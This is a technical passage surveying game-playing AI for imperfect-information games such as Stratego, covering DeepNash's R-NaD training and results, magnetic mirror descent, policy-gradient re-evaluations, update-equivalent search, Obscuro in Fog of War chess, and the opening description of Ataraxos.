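The last proof shows that, over repeated rounds, the settled policies approach an equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium gives every legal move a positive probability. Perolat, Munos and colleagues conjectured that the result holds without this condition but could not prove it. Rock-paper-scissors meets the condition, but Stratego almost certainly does not, because no sound player would ever attack a known Bomb with the Marshal. The proof also assumes that each round finishes exactly and that the program uses the version with the division. The theory therefore gave a good reason to try the method on Stratego but did not guarantee that it would approach an equilibrium.

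Their experiments used neural networks on four small games. In Leduc poker, they measured the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. The lowest total was 0.10, against 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play and at least 0.2 for the other methods in a standard software library. The improvement is small, but it came from the current policy of a single network, without storing a sample of all past play. This result came from a simpler variant that kept the reference fixed and gradually reduced η from 1 to 0.05. When η became too small, learning sometimes diverged. Updating the reference every 75,000 steps let the program keep η high throughout, so its exact value mattered less.

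The largest of the four games, a version of Liar's Dice, has 24,576 information sets, only a few thousand more than the number of ways to arrange a Barrage army on a fixed set of squares. Magnetic mirror descent later used the same kind of penalty in a simpler way, but DeepNash was the first program to apply the idea to full Stratego.

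## DeepNash reaches expert level, 2022

Before 2022, researchers had tested R-NaD only on small games such as Leduc poker. DeepMind then used it to train DeepNash on full Stratego, and DeepNash became the first program to play the game as well as human experts. It uses a neural network trained by self-play, a procedure for removing unlikely moves, and some hand-written rules for matches, but no search.

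Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as model-free, meaning that it doesn't explicitly estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. They argue that doing so would be ineffective, or even impossible, early in a game, when a player knows very little about the opponent. DeepNash therefore avoids the list of 10^33 setups that the poker methods would need. The network can still learn to treat a piece differently because of how it has moved, but it never outputs an estimate of what the piece is that anyone could read or check.

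### What the network receives and produces

The network receives the position as a stack of ten-by-ten grids. Some show DeepNash's own pieces. Others show which types each enemy piece could still be under the rules. For example, a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb. DeepNash also receives the types that each of its own pieces could still be from the opponent's point of view, so it can account for what the opponent already knows.

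The remaining grids show the last 40 moves, 20 by each player, so in a long game they cover only a small part of the history. If an enemy piece made a strange retreat on turn 100, the network's input on turn 200 shows that the piece has moved, but not how. DeepNash can't go back over odd moves from much earlier in the game, as De Boer did to find a Flag.

The network's shared layers shrink the board to a coarser grid and then restore it to full size, which combines local detail with patterns across the whole board. Four separate parts, called heads, then produce the outputs. One head sets up the 40 pieces one at a time, taking earlier placements into account. This lets DeepNash vary where it puts the Flag and still put Bombs around it, which it couldn't do if it chose each piece's square independently.

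Two other heads choose moves, one picking the piece and the other its destination. Each therefore chooses from at most 100 squares, instead of from 10,000 pairs of squares. The last head estimates the result of the game.

During a match, DeepNash chooses each move by running its network once to get a probability for each option, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. It therefore uses the same small amount of computation for an obvious capture as for a decision that settles the game.

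### Running R-NaD on full Stratego

R-NaD penalizes a player for moving away from a reference policy, lets the policy settle, and then makes the settled policy the new reference. The proofs require a program to calculate exact payoffs and finish each round of learning. Neither is possible in Stratego, so Perolat and colleagues had to approximate.

DeepMind's researchers used a frozen copy of the network as the reference policy. For each move in a training game, the program adjusted the reward according to how the current network's probability for that move differed from the frozen copy's. The strength of this adjustment, η, was 0.2, the same value as in the rock-paper-scissors example. After a fixed number of training steps, a newer copy became the reference, whether or not the policy had settled. To avoid changing all the rewards at once, DeepMind's published R-NaD code blends the old reference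 into the new one over the first half of each round.

DeepNash estimated payoffs from finished games using a method called v-trace, which works backwards through a game and combines the rewards that followed each move with the network's predictions of the result. It also adjusts for changes in the network since that game. If the current network would choose a move half as often as the version that played it, v-trace gives half the weight to what followed. If the current network would choose the move more often, the weight stays at one, so that a few unusual games can't dominate the estimate.

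Another method, neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), uses these estimates to update the policy. The network gives every legal move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. An ordinary policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the move's advantage over the average, multiplied by the move's current probability. If a move has an advantage of 0.5 but the policy plays it only 1% of the time, its score changes by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the policy plays a move with the same advantage half the time, that move's score changes by 0.25. NeuRD doesn't multiply by the probability, so it changes both scores by 0.5.

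NeuRD helps when the best move keeps changing. In the endgame with two possible Flag squares, a hider that has almost stopped using the right-hand square needs to return to it once the attacker starts striking left every time. With an ordinary policy gradient, the hider returns very slowly at first, while the attacker commits even more to the left. NeuRD lets the hider respond sooner. Its update rule is also closer to the equations behind the convergence proofs.

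### Removing unlikely moves

The conversion from scores to probabilities gives every legal move, even a terrible one, some chance of being played. These small chances matter because Stratego games are long. If a player makes 500 moves and each carries a 0.1% chance of throwing away the Marshal, the chance of doing so at some point is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

In self-play, the opponent makes the same mistakes, so the program learns to wait for them, according to a comment in DeepMind's code. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed unlikely moves during the last part of training as well as in matches, so that the network could learn to play against an opponent that no longer made these mistakes.

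The published code drops every move with a probability below 3% and rounds the rest to multiples of 1/32. For example, if five moves have probabilities of 52%, 30%, 15%, 2% and 1%, the last two disappear and the others become 17/32, 10/32 and 5/32, or about 53%, 31% and 16%.

The same step can remove a rare bluff that belongs in the equilibrium. In the earlier bluffing game, suppose only one in twenty of Blue's hidden pieces is strong. Blue should then bluff with 2.6% of its weak pieces, so that two thirds of its threats are real. A 3% cut-off removes those bluffs. Red can then safely retreat from every threat, and Blue's average falls from 0.075 to 0.05. This loss is small compared with the benefit of avoiding blunders, but the final policy differs slightly from the one R-NaD was designed to reach.

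In matches, DeepNash also used hand-written rules that corrected some obvious errors, so its results measure the combined strength of the network and the rules.

### Training and its cost

Training used 1,024 nodes of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, with 256 playing the games and 768 updating the network. Sokota and colleagues put the total at about 5.5 billion games and between 5 and 10 trillion training examples. At 768 games per update, 5.5 billion games is about 7.2 million updates.

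Sokota and colleagues also asked one of DeepNash's developers how long the training had taken. The developer recalled two to three months on third-generation TPUs, which means the system finished roughly 700 to 1,000 games per second. They estimate that the same run would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at Google's 2025 prices, or about $2 per node per hour. Ataraxos later cost a few thousand dollars to train.

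The estimate is rough, since it depends on one person's memory and on prices from three years later. DeepMind belongs to the company that makes the chips, so its real cost may have been quite different. The figure also covers only the final training run, not salaries or any earlier experiments. But even if it is ten times too high, few university groups could have afforded to repeat the work.

### Results against other programs

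DeepNash played eight older programs and won every game against two of them, Probe and Master of the Flag. It played 800 games against each of the other six, and its lowest win rate was 97.1%, against Demon of Ignorance. Physics Today reported that DeepNash won 97% of the time against other programs, which is closer to its lowest win rate than to its average.

These scores show that DeepNash was far stronger than earlier programs, but they are weak evidence of how it would do against good human players. Ataraxos later played five of the same programs and won between 97 and 99 of its 100 games against each, about the same as DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues concluded that this set of opponents was useful only as a sanity check. When two programs both beat weaker opponents in nearly every game, their few losses may come from the opponents' lucky gambles and can't show which program is better.

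### Fifty games on Gravon

DeepNash's main test against people took place on the Gravon site over two weeks in early April 2022. It played 50 ranked games and won 42, or 84%. This gave it a rating of 1799 and third place in both the site's 2022 ranking for classic Stratego and its all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002. Its opponents didn't know they were playing a program.

Fifty games is a fairly small sample. If the games were independent, 42 wins would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a player who scores 71% is about 160 points stronger than the opposition, and one who scores 92% is about 420 points stronger. If Gravon's scale works similarly, good or bad luck could have had a large effect on DeepNash's third-place ranking.

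A rating also depends on how strong the other players are. An 84% score corresponds to a lead of about 290 Elo points, which would put DeepNash's average opponent at around 1,500 on Gravon's scale. A player with that rating might be a good club player or a beginner, depending on who uses the site.

Perolat and colleagues described Gravon as the world's biggest online Stratego platform and DeepNash's opponents as the site's top expert players. But Sokota and colleagues write that most of the player base had moved elsewhere by 2022, and the site's final ranking for that year lists only 25 players. They judge that DeepNash's opponents were far from the level of the world's best. Both descriptions can be true, because the best players on a declining site may be well below the best in the world.

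The all-time ranking partly answers this objection, since it includes people who played when the site was busier. But DeepNash never played most of them, so it can be compared with a champion from 2008 only through a chain of shared opponents, and each link adds some error. DeepNash's rating also came from only 50 games, while a person's may have come from hundreds.

### How high a win rate could be

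The 84% win rate is hard to judge, partly because nobody knew how often even a perfect Stratego player would win. A chess program much stronger than its opponent almost never loses, but a weaker Stratego player can gamble on the identity of a hidden piece and be right.

In an online discussion of the DeepNash paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a reasonably strong player who took big risks could beat a perfect opponent 10 to 20% of the time, though he said he had played little Stratego. The Stratego player who started the discussion, sanxiyn (2022), partly agreed in *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*. In this player's view, novices can't beat experts, but experts could sometimes beat even a perfect player, because choosing between hidden plans is somewhat like rock-paper-scissors.

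Later results suggest that DeepNash had more room to improve than Christiano's guess implies. Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half a win, and Niemeijer is much stronger than DeepNash's typical opponent on Gravon. A perfect program would probably have won well over 84% of DeepNash's 50 games there.

Christiano's stronger point was that even in games without hidden information, a program usually goes through a long stretch in which it beats people between 60% and 99% of the time. Crossing that stretch may take a hundred times more computation, or equivalent improvements in method. A score of 84% fits a program partway through it.

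### Setups, bluffs and the word "deception"

DeepNash's setups resemble those of strong human players. Perolat and colleagues report that it almost always puts the Flag on the back row and usually protects it with Bombs, but sometimes leaves a gap in them. The Marshal and the General often start on opposite sides of the board. The Spy tends to be fairly near the General or a Colonel, where it can deter the enemy Marshal. Bombs seldom appear on the front row. DeepNash developed these habits without seeing any human games, which is some evidence that they are sound.

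The published games include several bluffs. In one, DeepNash chased a Colonel with a hidden Scout as if it were the Marshal, risking only the Scout. The values of the pieces help to explain why this bluff is so hard to answer. By the points in Schadd's program, a Colonel that turns and fights gains 10 points if the pursuer is a Scout and loses 175 if it is the Marshal. Fighting gains points on average only if the probability of a Scout is above 175/185, or about 95%. A player who is only fairly sure that the threat is a bluff should still retreat, provided that retreating gives up little.

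In another, more complicated bluff with a Scout, DeepNash moved the still unidentified piece close to the opponent's Marshal. Few pieces have reason to approach a Marshal, and the obvious one is the Spy, which captures the Marshal if it attacks first. A few moves later, DeepNash's Major captured a Lieutenant nearby. This won material and protected the bluff, because the Lieutenant could have captured the Scout and revealed that it wasn't the Spy.

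In two other games, described earlier, DeepNash gave up material for information and turned down a capture that would have exposed its General. Unlike Schadd's program, DeepNash had no hand-set bonus for secrecy. Its training used only the results of games and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Perolat and colleagues caution that words like "deception" and "bluff" describe how the moves look to a person and don't imply that the program intends to mislead anyone. The small bluffing game supports this. A policy that threatens with half of its weak pieces can emerge simply because policies that threaten more or less often do worse against an opponent who adapts. Training doesn't require the program to represent what the other player thinks, although the network may have learned to do something similar.

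The developers chose these games because they were interesting. The games show that DeepNash can bluff and sacrifice pieces in ways that experienced players recognise, but don't show how often it did so or how often the attempts failed. Perolat and colleagues also released videos of four complete games against human experts, which give a fairer picture of its ordinary play.

### Whether DeepNash mastered Stratego

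DeepMind announced in December 2022 that Stratego "has now been mastered", and news coverage largely echoed the claim. Physics Today credited the researchers in its headline with solving the game theory behind Stratego. In a news report reposted on Slashdot as *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego*, DeepMind researcher Karl Tuyls said the work had shown that Stratego "does not require search techniques to solve it". Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind Libratus and Pluribus, called the results impressive.

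Tuyls's claim is reasonable if "solve" means reaching expert level without search, which DeepNash had done. The word is wrong in the sense that poker researchers gave it. Cepheus's developers could calculate how much the best possible opponent would win from it, and nobody can do that for full Stratego.

Perolat and colleagues also wrote that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit, and they cited its Gravon ranking as evidence. But the convergence proofs don't cover a program trained with so many approximations, and the ranking measures average results against whoever happens to be playing, not how exploitable the program is.

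The two can differ widely even in the simplest case. In the endgame with two possible Flag squares, a hider who always uses the left square wins half the games against attackers who strike at random, the same share a perfect player would win. But an attacker who notices the pattern wins every game.

People on Gravon had little chance to notice anything like that. Sokota and colleagues point out that the opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes programs make. They also didn't know that its strategy was fixed. A trick that worked once against DeepNash would have stayed just as effective for all 50 games, whereas a human might have adapted to it. Because these were casual online games that weren't announced as a formal test, some opponents may not have been trying their hardest.

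Keeping the program's identity secret had an advantage, because people who know they are playing a computer may change their style. The Gravon games therefore measure DeepNash's average strength against ordinary human play well, but they are a poor test of whether a determined opponent could find a weakness.

Of the top players, De Boer gave the most favourable opinion of DeepNash. After playing it, De Boer was not surprised by its later ranking and expected it to "do very well" at the human world championship. De Boer had won that title and built a Stratego program, and so was well placed to judge, but was also a co-author of the DeepNash paper.

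DeepNash went to a world championship the following year, as a demonstration outside the competition. According to Sokota and colleagues, it won 19 games and lost nine. Winning 68% of games against people who had travelled to a world championship is a strong result, and in that sense De Boer was right. But DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it, including Niemeijer, which suggests that the very best players were still better.

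It isn't clear how much of the fall from 84% to 68% came from stronger opponents. These players knew they were facing a program and could have watched each other's games, so some may have found ways to exploit it. The samples are also small. With 28 games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 82%, which overlaps with the range for Gravon.

Sokota and colleagues had an interest in the comparison, since they had built a rival program and wanted to claim the first superhuman result. But their strongest evidence doesn't depend on their judgement, because anyone can count the players in Gravon's 2022 ranking, and the 2023 losses came at a public event. Zewe, writing for MIT's news office, also says that no program before Ataraxos had beaten top-ranked Stratego players by a large margin.

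On this evidence, DeepNash was an expert player but probably not as good as the world's best. It was still far stronger than the earlier programs, since it had won most of its games at a world championship.

A match between DeepNash and Ataraxos would have shown how far apart they were in strength. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for one and offered to build any software needed. DeepMind replied that the match was impossible because DeepNash's code no longer worked.

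## Simpler learning rules and search without listing every possibility, 2022 to 2025

DeepNash was complicated to train and could not search. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers found that much simpler learning rules could do as well or better, and that a program could search without listing every hidden possibility. Ataraxos later combined these two ideas.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced a learning rule called magnetic mirror descent. As in R-NaD, a reference policy stops the learner from going in circles. R-NaD changes the game's rewards to keep the policy near the reference, while magnetic mirror descent leaves the rewards alone and changes the update. The new probability of a move a is proportional to

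[π(a) × ρ(a)^(ηα) × exp(η × q(a))]^(1/(1 + ηα)).

The program works this out for every legal move, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

| Part of the formula | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| π(a) | The current policy's probability of playing a | Makes each update start from the current policy |
| exp(η × q(a)) | q(a) is the average result of playing a and then following the current policy; η is the step size | Raises the probability of moves with good results, faster if η is large |
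| ρ(a)^(ηα) | ρ(a) is the probability of a under the reference policy, or magnet; α is the temperature | Favours moves that the magnet plays often, more strongly if α is large |
| The power 1/(1 + ηα) | A number slightly below one | Weakens the policy's existing preferences a little at every update |

In this formula, α is the strength of the pull towards the reference. The account of R-NaD used η for that, but η has a different role here. If α is zero, the magnet and the power both drop out, leaving a standard rule that circles in rock-paper-scissors.

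In the endgame with two possible Flag squares, one update lowers Red's probability of striking left from 70% to 64.2%. Blue hides the Flag on the left only 20% of the time, so striking left is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 to Red, and striking right is worth +0.6. With η and α both at 0.2, the value factor multiplies the 70% for left by e^(−0.12) and the 30% for right by e^(0.12), which after scaling gives 64.7% left. The magnet plays each side half the time, so its factor is the same for both moves and cancels out. The power then lowers the 64.7% to 64.2%.

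This continues until the update no longer changes anything. Setting the new policy equal to the old one and cancelling shows that the policy settles when

π(a) is proportional to ρ(a) × exp(q(a)/α).

If the magnet plays every move equally often, this is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better moves more often but sometimes still choose worse ones. In the biased rock-paper-scissors game, with α at 0.2, this equilibrium is the policy R-NaD reached at the end of its first round, because both methods balance the same payoffs against the same pull.

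### Large steps first, small steps later

Sokota and colleagues proved that the policy approaches this settled point exponentially fast in games where each player moves once, provided the step size η is no greater than α divided by the square of the largest payoff. Payoffs in the endgame are +1 and −1, so with α at 0.2, η can be up to 0.2. At that step size, each update cuts the distance to the settled point by at least about 4%, so after 100 updates at most about 2% of the original distance remains.

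A lower temperature α lets the policy settle closer to a Nash equilibrium but makes learning much slower. With α at 0.02, the step size η can be at most 0.02, and the guaranteed reduction is only 0.04% per update, so the same progress could take about 100 times as many updates. One sensible compromise is to start with a high temperature and large steps, then lower both during training. Another is to keep the temperature constant and let the magnet slowly follow the policy, much as R-NaD does in separate rounds.

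In experiments on small games, both matched or beat CFR, though CFR+ was still the best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent took fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach an exploitability of about 0.08, while the early form of R-NaD had taken 200,000.

The theory is less complete than the experiments. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability stays above zero if the magnet and temperature are fixed, and reports no known convergence proof for versions that change either one. For games with many turns, the 2022 proof requires a special way of representing a policy as a whole. In practice, a neural network applies the rule separately in each situation. That version converged in four small games, but there is no proof that it always does. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024), Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved a related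 result for another policy-gradient method, which guarantees that some policy reached during training, not necessarily the last, comes close to a regularised equilibrium.

### Were the special methods necessary?

The formula for magnetic mirror descent gives a new policy that balances a high average value against staying close to the magnet and to the current policy. Ordinary policy-gradient methods had been doing much the same for years. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose method from 2017, raises the average value, gives a bonus for randomness and limits the size of each update by clipping. When the magnet gives every action equal probability, the pull towards it acts much like PPO's bonus for randomness.

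Yet PPO had a bad reputation in games with hidden information. In their 2023 paper on search, Sokota and colleagues reported results for two small games on a scale where 100 means a trained opponent won every game against the program being tested. In one game, PPO scored 100 after ten million training steps, the same as a program that always played the first legal move on its list. Magnetic mirror descent scored 20.

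In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had used PPO with the wrong settings. PPO's usual settings come from single-player problems, where a program needs less randomness. Researchers also expected PPO to fail, so they had little reason to tune it.

Testing this required a reliable measure of exploitability. Researchers had mostly measured it in tiny games such as Leduc poker, where a program visits the same few situations repeatedly. In larger games they had relied on matches between programs or on opponents trained to find weaknesses, and neither gives an exact figure.

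Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly for five larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making claims about all four. The other four games are two versions each of noughts and crosses and three-by-three Hex, in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board. In all four, neither player can see the other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

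| Game | Information sets | Game states | First player's average result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 236 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.55 |

They compared seven methods. Three were general-purpose policy gradients: PPO, a variant of it called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The other four were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER, a neural-network version of CFR. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings in each game and ran each combination three times, for 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best combinations for each method and game ten more times, adding 1,750 runs. The second stage matters because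 the best of 50 results is partly luck. Together, the 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 processor hours.

The general-purpose methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO in most, though some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched or came close to the general-purpose methods in a few cases but were usually worse. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

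In the MIT EECS news article *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, Sokota says the field "hadn't done the engineering work required to rigorously evaluate the algorithms". That explanation seems fair. PPO's earlier failures were real, but they came mostly from giving the program too little incentive to stay random.

### Limits and replies

These experiments don't establish that specialised methods are worse in general, and Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that they do. Four of the five games are fairly similar. The study used the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although researchers have since published dozens of variants. Some of the researchers had also helped to invent magnetic mirror descent, so they had a stake in the result. To address this, the team included every run in the paper and released the code.

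The short training runs are a more serious problem for anyone interested in Stratego. Each run lasted ten million steps, while DeepNash trained on billions of games, and preliminary tests suggested that every method would have kept improving with more training. Short runs may also hurt R-NaD more than the other methods, because it works in rounds. The results are good evidence that a simple method is worth trying on a large game, but they can't show that R-NaD was a poor choice for DeepNash.

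*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised neural version of CFR that converges faster than other neural methods in typical test games. A comparison with only ESCHER doesn't show how such a program would do against a well-tuned PPO.

Other researchers have had mixed success with general-purpose methods. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) tested several on a small takeover auction game with about 6,655 states, measuring the exploitability of the average of each program's late policies. PPG reached 0.0007, close to an exact equilibrium. PPO averaged 0.031 but varied a lot between runs, and a more basic policy gradient got stuck near 0.37. Neural fictitious self-play did not converge in the time allowed.

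Some researchers still use the older methods. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of test games, combines PPO with neural fictitious self-play to prevent cycling. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a test based on a fighting game, instead uses PPO with a large bonus for randomness, citing Rudolph and colleagues. It also includes a method that pulls the network towards a running average of its own past weights. This method is similar to a moving magnet and has beaten the plain bonus for randomness on standard tests.

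In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) found a different weakness in PPO. In the endgame with two Flag squares, Red strikes each side half the time at equilibrium, so hiding the Flag on the left averages zero for Blue. But each game ends in +1 or −1, and PPO learns from that noisy result. In a game like chess, the noise fades as the program becomes surer of its moves, but with hidden information it never goes away because good players keep choosing at random.

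The remedy uses a second network that estimates the value of every possible move. During training, this network receives both players' hidden information, while the playing network receives only what its own player would know. The program averages the estimates over all the moves a player might have chosen, instead of relying on the one the player chose. In the endgame, an accurate second network would give the correct value of zero after a single game.

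This change cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of the other general-purpose methods, and needed about 5% more computation. Those tuned versions had already done better than the ones Rudolph and colleagues reported, so the 2025 results understated what simple methods could do. In no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina's program, which uses no search, beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. They don't consider the win decisive, but it is striking for a method with so little designed specifically for poker.

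### Search as one more learning step

A good learning rule can also be the basis of a search method. Sokota and colleagues developed this idea in a 2023 paper and called it update equivalence. A search is update-equivalent to a learning rule if, in every situation, it gives each move the same probability that the rule would give it after one more update. The program therefore only needs to improve its policy slightly in its current situation, rather than solve part of the game.

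The program first samples a possible hidden state, such as an arrangement of the opponent's pieces, according to its belief. For each legal move, it uses its trained policy to play both sides to the end of the game and records the result. It repeats this with new samples until time runs out. It then averages the results for each move, puts the averages into the learning rule as q(a), and picks a move at random according to the updated policy's probabilities. With enough samples, the result is practically the same as a real learning update.

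An update-equivalent search can devote all its computation to the hand or setup the program actually has, whereas search with public belief states must also plan for others the program could have had. The program can skip this extra planning because, with a different hand or setup, it would have run the same calculation starting from that one.

The choice of learning rule is crucial. If the rule is to play the move with the best average result, the method becomes Monte Carlo search, an old technique that works in games without hidden information. The earlier bluffing game shows why it can fail in Stratego. Red loses 1 by retreating from a threat, while standing loses 3 against a strong piece and gains 3 against a weak one.

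Suppose training has stopped a little short of equilibrium. Blue bluffs with 40% of its weak pieces instead of 50%, and Red retreats from 60% of threats instead of 75%. Out of 1,000 sampled threats, about 714 come from strong pieces, so standing loses Red 1.29 on average, which is worse than retreating. With η at 1, α at 0.1 and a magnet that weights both actions equally, one step of magnetic mirror descent raises Red's probability of retreating from 60% to about 65%.

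| Red's method | How often Red retreats | Most that Blue can average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, no search | 60% | 0.90 |
| Search, then play the best move | 100% | 1.00 |
| Search, then one step of magnetic mirror descent | 65% | 0.85 |
| Equilibrium | 75% | 0.75 |

The simple search correctly finds that retreating is better, but it makes Red easier to exploit than it would be with no search. The smaller step takes Red closer to equilibrium. A much larger step could overshoot it, so the step size matters during a match as well as in training.

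### What the first tests showed

Most of the 2023 evidence came from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and try to score 25 points together. For cooperative games, Sokota and colleagues could leave out the magnet and prove that a small enough step never makes the team worse. Their search raised the average score from 24.24 to 24.62 and took two seconds per move. From a similar starting point, the best search based on public information also scored 24.62 but took 180 seconds per move.

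The researchers then tried a version with seven cards per hand, which has too many possible deals to list. Their search scored 24.28, still at two seconds per move, while the best of the older methods scored 24.18 and took at least 100 seconds. Scores near the maximum are hard to improve, and even small gains there can be meaningful. In an earlier study, going from 24.53 to 24.61 raised the share of perfect games from 71.1% to 75.5%.

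The evidence from games between opponents was weaker. In Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, adding the search to a program that moved at random reduced its exploitability from 74 and 78 out of 100, respectively, to 50 in both games, using only ten sampled states at a time. But a random player is easy to improve, and magnetic mirror descent without search reached 20 and 15 after ten million training steps. Search also tended to improve a partly trained program's results against other programs, though these tests didn't measure its exploitability. There was also no proof that the search would work in such games, since it depends on magnetic mirror descent converging.

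The samples also assume that everyone has been following the trained policy. If the search changes the program's play a lot, the beliefs about its pieces no longer match how it plays. In Hanabi, large policy changes made the search less useful and could even lower the score. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) addresses this by training the sample-generating network during the search, so that the beliefs change along with the strategy. This allows larger policy changes but adds computation to each move.

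### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess. Obscuro still solves part of the game during play but leaves out most of what the poker methods would include. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the king.

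A player can often narrow the position down to a manageable list. This list averaged 17,264 positions in a sample of Obscuro's games, although it can exceed a billion. The difficulty is reasoning about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. White may consider a certain position possible. In that position, Black would consider a second one possible, in which White would consider a third possible, and so on. Safe search as the poker programs do it has to follow the whole chain. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions that are nine links apart, even though each arises after only two moves by each player. The full set of linked positions can exceed 10^18, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player hold'em.

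Obscuro cuts the chain short by keeping only the positions it considers possible and those its opponent might consider possible as a result. This can lead to mistakes, because a discarded position may affect the right strategy. But the remaining positions still include uncertainty on both sides, so the program can find bluffs. In one game, it captured a defended piece with a bishop. Black's queen could have recaptured, but Black couldn't tell whether a hidden white queen was guarding the square.

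On each turn, Obscuro updates its full list of possible positions and samples up to a few hundred of them. It combines these with the search tree from its previous turn and runs a fast version of CFR on the result. Meanwhile, it extends the tree at positions that at least one player's current strategy is likely to reach, and uses the chess program Stockfish to evaluate the new positions. When time runs out, it randomises among at most three moves, or plays a single move if it can't confirm that its strategy is safe.

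That last restriction made a surprisingly large difference. Obscuro scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version that could randomise more freely. DeepNash had also benefited from removing unlikely moves, probably for a similar reason: a strategy calculated in a few seconds contains small errors, and choosing moves at random sometimes selects a mistaken one.

Obscuro was much stronger than anything before it:

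| Opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Top-ranked human player | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The top-ranked player, rated 2318, played ten games on each of two days and had the night in between to study the first ten. Obscuro won 16 of the 20 games, a small sample that is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Even the lower figure would make Obscuro the better player when each side has three minutes plus two seconds per move. The program ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

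In a June 2025 preprint, Zhang and Sandholm described Fog of War chess as the largest turn-based zero-sum game, by amount of hidden information, in which a program had reached superhuman level. The claim was reasonable then, but the Ataraxos results had made it outdated by the time Zhang and Sandholm (2026) repeated it in the conference version. A Fog of War chess player may face a few billion possible positions in an extreme case, while a Stratego player starts with 1.4 × 10^33 possible enemy setups. Counting both players' hidden information gives about 10^18 possibilities for Fog of War chess and 10^66 for Stratego.

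The difference in size also rules out using Obscuro's method directly in Stratego. Obscuro samples only a few hundred positions, but it draws them from a complete list held in memory, and Stratego has too many positions to list. Sampling all setups with equal probability would be a poor substitute because most are too bad to use. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a program for larger games could sample from a model of how the opponent plays and learn to evaluate positions itself. Obscuro takes its evaluations from Stockfish, which treats every piece as visible. Doing the same in Stratego would be especially risky because such a program would assign no value to keeping the Marshal hidden.

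## How Ataraxos learns and searches, 2025

Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces from a learned model and evaluates positions with its own network. Zhang and Sandholm had suggested both changes for games too large for Obscuro's complete list. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with three neural networks. One arranges the pieces before the game, one chooses moves, and one estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The first two learned through self-play without search. The third learned afterwards from self-play games using the finished versions of the first two, and Ataraxos needs it only for the search before each move of a match.

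All three are transformers, the kind of network used in large language models, but they are much smaller. The setup network has 12.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the move network 14.7 million and the belief network 57.1 million.

### One network for setups, another for moves

The setup network fills the player's four rows one square at a time, row by row. For each square it gives a probability for every type of piece still available, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the Flag's position can vary while the Bombs still end up around it. The program then decides at random whether to mirror the whole setup from left to right.

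The move network takes in a description of each of the 92 usable squares. It returns the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, along with a probability for every legal move. For each square, it computes two lists of numbers, one describing the square as a place to move from and the other as a place to move to. It scores a move by multiplying the starting square's "from" list by the destination's "to" list, entry by entry, and adding the products. Sokota and colleagues report that this design learned faster than simpler ones.

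Ataraxos receives much more history about each square than DeepNash did. It gets only the last 32 moves in order, against 40 for DeepNash, but it also gets a permanent record for every piece on the board. The record shows where the piece started and whether it has ever threatened a known Colonel, run away from a known Captain, passed up a chance to attack, or moved up to protect another piece. For captured pieces, the input shows where they started, where they were captured, and in what kind of battle.

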